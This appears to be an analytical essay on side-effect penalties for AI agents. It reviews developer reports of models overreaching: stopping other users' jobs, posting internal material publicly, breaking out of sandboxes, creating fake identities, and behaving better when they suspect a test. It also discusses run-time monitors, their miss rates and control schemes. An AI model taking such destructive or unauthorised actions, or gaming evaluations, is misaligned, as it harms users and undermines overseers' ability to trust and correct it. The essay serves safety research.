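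A language model's behaviour outside its training situations therefore depends on its pretraining as well as on which proxies fit the reward. A model penalised for deleting files might respond to an unfamiliar kind of damage as an agent in its pretraining text would have. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists both leftovers from pretraining and accidental proxies among the possible sources of misalignment. Anthropic expects both to be less severe than other sources because it sees no reason for them to make a model strategic or consistent across situations. That is reasonable for deliberate sabotage, the update's main subject, but an agent can also do damage without a strategy, for example by deleting the wrong database.

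Kutasov and colleagues also asked whether their models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content". However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The blackmail test also measures behaviour without identifying its cause inside the network.

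### Reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview

Blackmail is not a side effect in the usual sense. The closest evidence on side effects comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) noted that the model sometimes took risky actions without first asking the user.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from April, describes more serious cases. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation running on a server, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version was preparing internal material for a colleague and posted it on a public web page. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. A 24-hour round of tests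 before internal release had missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because it did not reproduce very long working sessions well.

Anthropic then built a test for this problem, in which the agent is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, is short of time, and cannot ask a human for guidance. The final version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time. Testers also marked an agent as ineffective if it gave up without looking for a safe alternative, which happened in a further 0.5% of cases. An agent like the idle robot would have been marked ineffective, so the model did not achieve its low rate of damage by doing nothing.

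The model's training makes this result harder to interpret. Anthropic had adjusted the training several times with such behaviour in mind, and it credits the improvement partly to "training interventions" that it does not name. However, it reports that its assessments used different prompts and scenarios from training, so this was at least a held-out test. Another language model also simulated the computer system in the test, and the agent may have noticed that the system wasn't real.

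In a second test, Anthropic took transcripts of real sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let each model choose what to do next. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview, though its best-aligned model so far, probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger than a novice's because the expert leads harder climbs. If destructive actions become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times as much damage, the total damage is ten times greater. An impact penalty is supposed to depend on the size of the damage as well as its frequency, but the published rates mostly measure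 how often incidents occur.

Anthropic also looked inside the network during some of the bad episodes. It often found active representations of rule violation or concealment, even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. Anthropic similarly reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while aware that they were transgressive. If this reading is right, a lack of competence doesn't fully explain the failures, because the model acted even though its network represented the action as breaking a rule.

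### Low rates and few opportunities

In monitored internal use, Mythos Preview and its earlier versions tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of individual outputs. Anthropic reported the same upper limit for overreaching actions by a later model, Mythos 5.1.

Most completions give a model no reason to overreach. Mythos Preview attempted to overreach most often when it lacked the access it needed or when a fault prevented it from finishing the task. The office agents in *Instrumental Choices* likewise took forbidden shortcuts mostly when the official procedure was blocked. A developer could therefore halve the published rate of overreach without making the model more careful, by adding an equal number of harmless requests to the total.

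In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The rate of these incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first search found three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds included a fourth incident but found no others as severe. The four incidents amount to about one in 120 million transcripts, though many of these gave the model no comparable opportunity.

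### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

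Anthropic has since tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

This is a drop of more than 90% in a kind of overreach that can cause real damage. But Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3% in the same test, so the drop may be large because Mythos 5's rate was unusually high, rather than because Mythos 5.2's is unusually low.

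It is unclear what training, if any, produced the fall, and Anthropic does not appear to have credited a particular method. The closest thing to an explanation is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, before Mythos 5.2 came out. It discusses reckless behaviour in general and attributes much of it to flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Some of these tasks could be solved by cheating, and others only by cheating.

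To test whether rewarding cheating can cause overreach elsewhere, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several publicly available Claude models. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can have this effect, although another language model simulated all the systems under attack.

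In April, Anthropic had stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including broken tasks. If repairs like these explain the fall to 3.1%, the fall is weak evidence about penalties. The developers would have stopped the R term in the penalised reward R − λd from rewarding damage, which is different from teaching a model to act on d.

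This behaviour was also rare in training, which might make it hard to reduce with a penalty. Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes, to download data that made the task easier. If the rate were the same for every task, only about 0.4% of groups of eight episodes would include this behaviour. Getting round the restrictions could also earn the model more reward, so a penalty would have to outweigh that gain.

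Anthropic's August account also describes a reward that taught a model a proxy for the intended behaviour. While training Mythos Preview, the company rewarded honesty, and the model learned to add excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. A penalty for side effects could similarly teach an agent to add warnings to its work while doing as much damage as before.

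### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness weakens all these results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use. Anthropic found signs inside Mythos Preview's network that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

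A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing what it does, so Anthropic also scored how far this awareness shaped the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge model looked for a link between internal signs of awareness and a concrete choice. It found one in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the same post, cheema objects that these figures do not show how much the choices changed or whether they changed for the better.

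In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, trained models to reason about written principles against covert rule-breaking. On tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test, which weakens the result as evidence of generalisation. When the researchers directly varied the models' awareness of being tested, raising it reduced covert actions and lowering it increased them. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

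In a smaller experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. On a task where the model often cheated, adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative and tried the line on only one task. The line may also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome. Even so, the difference between the two versions suggests that a newer model can be more sensitive to signs of a test.

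A simple calculation shows how much such sensitivity could matter. Let a be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, and r its rate of overreach when it does not. If suspicion multiplies that rate by k, the measured rate m is

m = r × (1 − a + ka)

With m at 3.1%, as in the sandbox test, the rate without suspicion would be:

| Share of cases with suspicion | If suspicion prevents all overreach (k = 0) | If it cuts overreach to a fifth (k = 0.2) |
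|---|---|---|
| 43% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| 96% | 78% | 13% |

These figures show that a low measured rate becomes very hard to interpret once a model classifies nearly every test as a possible test. More clean trials would not help much, because the 3/n bound would still apply only to situations that the model classifies the same way. The figures are not estimates for Mythos 5.2, because the two shares come from other tests and measure different things.

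Anthropic holds that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that it could undermine them considerably, and much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. This is a strong point because a harmless model has little reason to behave differently in a test, while a deceptively aligned one would have reason to comply whenever it detected signs of a test. The assessments would then be least reliable for the models that are most important to detect.

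Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access to the real internet. When the models found evidence of this, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing nothing was real. In its preliminary investigation, Anthropic identified recklessness and this motivated reasoning as the two main failures.

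A model might therefore be more careful in a test that seems to be about its conduct, and less careful in one that seems to be a harmless exercise. In its constitution, Anthropic encourages Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Checking this requires matched trials like those for the camera robot. Some would vary whether the model suspects a test, and others would vary whether it thinks the damage is real.

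## Whether learning the penalty is the hardest step, and methods that avoid it

Even a model that learned its penalty perfectly would be safe only if the penalty formula measured the right thing and the people running the model kept the penalty strict. Both conditions are hard enough to meet that learning the penalty is not obviously the hardest step.

### The case that writing the formula is harder

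Nobody has found a satisfactory baseline. One option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. This solves the problem of the sandwich, but it gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. For example, an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt can lower its penalty by putting the vase back after collecting the reward, because the vase would have fallen and broken if the agent had done nothing. In Turner's AXRP interview, the host described an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

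Comparing only with doing nothing at the last step removes this incentive, because once the vase is safe, a safe vase is the default. But it also discourages repairs that people want. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna described a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The default then includes the open door and any wind or burglars that come through it, so the robot is penalised for closing the door. Krakovna had once concluded that the last-step baseline was clearly better, but cases like this changed her mind.

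She suggested going back to the older baseline and putting the benefits of the task into the task reward, for example by rewarding every moment the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. An agent that keeps collecting this reward also has a reason to resist being shut down. And if the task is to cure cancer, the designers would have to list all the good things people do with longer lives.

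Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as it is for an agent driving a car on a motorway. And in a world where small disturbances grow, almost any movement eventually changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues point out that better predictions make this worse, because an agent that foresees all these changes is penalised for nearly everything it does. There may then be no good value for λ.

### Can a formula measure harm without human values?

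Lindner and colleagues argue that a useful distance measure has to reflect what people value. Their example is an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction earns a reward of 10 and releases 2 kilograms of poison, while another earns the same reward and releases 5 kilograms of oxygen. If the penalty is λ per kilogram, the totals are 10 − 2λ and 10 − 5λ. The system therefore chooses the poison for any positive λ below 5, and shuts the plant down when λ is above 5.

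Krakovna also thinks that a measure with no information about human preferences probably can't be useful. Turner was more optimistic, telling AXRP that AUP seemed to preserve an agent's ability to do the right thing while giving it almost no information about what that was. The results in SafeLife support his view for worlds where damage to things people care about also limits the agent. The chemical plant is different, because a controller that has poisoned a river may be as able to pursue its own goals as before. When the host asked why AUP measures the agent's options instead of people's, Turner replied that people's options are much harder to specify.

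General definitions of harm have the same difficulty. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a utility function and a default action, and offers no general method for choosing the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also takes a utility function and a default value as given, and acknowledges that whether something counts as harm depends very much on both.

Krakovna thinks designers could build human preferences into a penalty, either through the way the agent represents the world or through the weights on its auxiliary goals. She is unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but thinks a separate penalty might be easier to inspect. Hubinger argues in a 2019 post, published as evhub, that an impact measure could fix a flawed reward only if it captured basically everything we might care about, and he does not see what the measure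 would add at that point.

### The case that incentives are harder

Turner's worry applies even if the formula is right and the agent follows it. He imagines a knob that sets how much impact an AI system may have. Turning it up lets the system do more, so competing firms will each be tempted to turn it up slightly further than the others. He compares this to the unilateralist's curse, in which many people decide separately whether to take a risk and the least cautious person determines the outcome. If 20 firms each had an independent 5% chance of turning the knob too far, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

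Some evidence suggests that people loosen safeguards that slow them down. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

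The figures describe individuals saving themselves trouble, not rival firms, and Anthropic published them to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. They also suggest that making the safeguard less burdensome would help. In business accounts, users who adopted the automatic check submitted about 25% more code changes, although they may have been more productive anyway. Firms would likewise have less reason to weaken an impact penalty if it prevented little useful work.

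### The case that learning is harder

Hubinger's objection to putting a penalty in the loss applies even to a perfect formula, so neither better specification nor a strict λ can remove the need for the agent to learn the penalty.

Failures of learning are also harder to find in advance. Researchers found the problems with the vase and the front door by thinking about simple cases or running agents in tiny worlds, and a firm that lowers λ knows it has done so. But a learned proxy may go unnoticed until the model encounters a situation nobody thought to test.

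*Small agents should know what their tools do* comes close to testing learning with the specification problem removed. A program could determine exactly when an agent had broken the rule about irreversible actions, and the agents' instructions also stated the rule. The agents still lost much of their habit of asking first when given new tools, so a correct rule was not enough, at least for small models trained on examples.

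### Whether the steps can be ranked

None of these researchers appears to have directly ranked the three steps by difficulty. Lindner and colleagues focus on the formula because their definition of side effects excludes failures of learning. Krakovna said that conceptual questions, such as the choice of baseline, excited her most, which doesn't mean she thinks they are the hardest. Turner mentioned competition first and inner alignment second, but he was listing reasons for pessimism, not ranking the steps. Hubinger doubts that penalties in the loss will help much with either the outer or the inner alignment problem.

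There may be no general answer to which step is hardest, because the choice of formula affects how hard the penalty is to learn. As an invented example, suppose a simple penalty for touching vases has a 50% chance of covering the damage that matters, and a network has an 80% chance of learning it. A more sophisticated penalty might have a 90% chance of covering the damage but only a 40% chance of being learned. The overall chances of success are 40% and 36%, but the weak point is specification for the simple penalty and learning for the sophisticated one. SafeLife is a real example of this trade-off. AUP handled spawners much better than a plain penalty on changed cells did, but the agents had to learn it from a network's imperfect estimates.

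Human values make an impact penalty harder to write as a formula, but a language model may learn "do not damage people's property" more easily than a value-free sum over auxiliary goals.

An agent that hasn't learned to tell harmful actions from harmless ones may hesitate to take either, which gives its owner a reason to lower λ.

### Scoring each action at run time

If learning the penalty is the obstacle, designers can leave the policy unchanged and check each action before the agent takes it. The system then computes the penalty while it runs, as a planning agent does.

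Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP for this purpose. A main agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for how useful it is. One of the options is always a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, then score every option. The penalty for action a in situation s is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

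where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. This is the AUP penalty with the overseers' scores in place of the Q-values. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 (harmless) to 1, and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will accept and η is a step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions offset the increase from one harmful action. If harm happened more often than once in 20 actions, λ would keep rising until the system chose the baseline action every time.

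Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the system always chooses the baseline action. With λ₀ at 0, λ̄ at 3 and η at 0.3, the average loss could exceed the target by 11 percentage points after 100 actions, but by only 1.1 points after 1,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, however unlike the earlier ones, and does not require the main agent to have learned anything about harm.

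It still requires a baseline action that is always harmless, which brings back the problem of the car on the motorway. The overseers must also give every other action a score at least slightly different from the baseline's, and the system must find out how much harm each action did. Delays in finding out and random noise that averages out add only temporary error, but a judge that consistently overlooks some kind of damage can permanently raise the true rate of harm.

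Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average loss. λ rises after harm occurs, which is too late if the agent has deleted the only backups. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### What the overseers contributed

The main experiment used 300 real software faults from SWE-bench Lite, a programming benchmark. For each fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch. The researchers secretly told it to put a security hole in the thorough patch half the time, on average. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers and scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The minimal patch was the baseline.

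For comparison, the last column of the table shows how many faults a system would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the minimal and thorough patches, while accepting the same share of patches with holes. These figures are calculated from the published results.

| Setting | Patches with holes accepted | Faults solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | – |
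| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method stayed close to its targets, as the theorem predicts. But it solved only 0.8 percentage points more faults than random choice would have, which is two or three faults out of 300. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the update rule works, but weak evidence that the overseers could tell which patches had holes.

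The overseers seem to have helped more in a text game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that counts ethical violations. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average game reward stayed about the same (55.5, compared with 54.0 for the unconstrained agent). Mixing the unconstrained agent with one that always took the safest option would have given a reward of about 46 at that violation rate. But rewards varied considerably between runs, and a language model judged the violations.

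### The scorer also has to generalise

With a run-time scorer, the scorer has to generalise instead of the policy. If the overseers see no difference between smashing a glass ornament and standing still, Δ is zero and no value of λ will prevent the accident.

Overman and Bayati also calculate the effect of smaller errors. A weight of B/(κ − 2σ) is enough to block every harmful action, where B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the baseline, κ is the smallest penalty that error-free overseers would give a harmful action, and σ is an upper bound on the overseers' total error. With B at 1 and κ at 0.5, the required weight is 2 without errors, 3.3 with σ at 0.1 and 10 with σ at 0.2. Once σ reaches 0.25, the formula no longer gives a safe weight. A higher weight also blocks more harmless actions, so poor overseers make the system less useful.

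*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) uses a different score, which multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by how bad the result would be. It also accounts for whether the action is reversible, so a doubtful edit can go to a sandbox and a doubtful payment to a person. In simulations of 20-action tasks, 7.0% of tasks had a seriously harmful mistake, compared with 14.8% for a system that had the same computing budget but ranked actions only by uncertainty. When the only available safeguard was an extra check, the share was 15.5%. However, the researchers assumed how well each safeguard would work. Their statistical bound also applies only if past examples come from the same distribution as the actions in use, so it does not cover new kinds of situations.

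The automatic check in Claude Code is a run-time scorer in commercial use. It uses a language model rather than an impact formula. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look dangerous and unauthorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. With only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

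In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Better knowledge of damage would not fix this, because the model misjudged what the task required. Side effects are hard to specify because they also depend on what the task requires.

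An imperfect scorer can still be better than human review. In a later experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Apollo Research also attacked the check with artificial examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that Anthropic had not seen and the old version would have missed, so the improvement generalised to some extent.

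Turner's worry about incentives applies more strongly to run-time scoring than to a learned penalty. An owner who finds the scorer annoying can switch it off immediately, but would need further training to remove learned behaviour from a network's weights.

Some designs use a veto instead of a penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* explains that a fixed penalty of 10 prevents a harmful action only as long as the action earns less than 10 more than the alternatives, while a veto removes the action from the choices. In a small simulated world, agents with a learned veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The veto's guarantee depends on a correct model of each action's consequences, and it covers only the kinds of world described in advance.

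### Checking the model's internals

Hubinger's alternative is to verify what a model computes, by training it to convince an overseer that its internal algorithm meets some standard of low impact. He was sceptical of this too, and thought it more promising to look inside the model for corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction.

He saw a better use for the mathematics of AUP. Suppose designers could separate a model into an objective and a general procedure for pursuing objectives. They could then check that the objective was acceptable and that the procedure did not favour some objectives over others. He calls the second property value-neutrality and measures it as

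neutrality(f, Y) = stdev { V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y in Y }

Y is a set of objectives, f(y) is the policy the procedure produces for objective y, and V_y is a policy's expected total reward on that objective. The formula calculates the standard deviation, across objectives, of the gain over doing nothing. If a procedure gains 5 on each of two objectives, the standard deviation is 0. If it gains 9 on one and 1 on the other, the standard deviation is 4. The average gain is 5 in both cases, so an average like the one in AUP would not distinguish them.

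The aim is to avoid an AI system much better at serving goals that are easy to specify than the other things people want. This differs from low impact because a procedure that added 1,000 to both objectives would also have a result of 0. Designers would therefore still need to check the objective.

A commenter on the post objected that a deceptive model might produce whatever gave a good neutrality score, then behave differently when nobody was measuring. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the model's internal algorithm, not its output. But he conceded that a model could still deceive in this way if it cared about what happened after the current episode, so designers would also need a guarantee that it did not.

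Another commenter doubted that designers could cleanly separate a model's objective from its procedure, and Hubinger did not show how to do it. The formula also has technical problems. If Y includes an impossible objective, such as building perpetual motion machines, no procedure can help with it. The gains might then be 5, 5 and 0, which have a standard deviation of about 2.4 even though the procedure treats both achievable objectives equally. Calculating V_y also requires knowing how a policy would perform in the situations it will meet in use, and Hubinger notes that designers cannot sample from these.

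### Restricting which models training can find

Matthew Barnett proposed training only models with an explicit optimiser at their core, which would make such checks easier. Designers could read the optimiser's objective and add an impact penalty to it, which would make the model more like a planning agent. Barnett intended the penalty only as a precaution during training and testing, in case the model tried something drastic before developers understood it.

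The restriction has to be tight enough for designers to see what the model is optimising, yet loose enough for training to find a capable model. Barnett admitted he found it hard to imagine exactly how to do this. The optimiser would still need to predict the effects of its actions, probably with a learned model of the world, and it could break an ornament because that model was wrong. Today's commercial language models are large networks without a readable objective. A firm that switched to a more restricted design would probably lose some capability, and its competitors might not switch.
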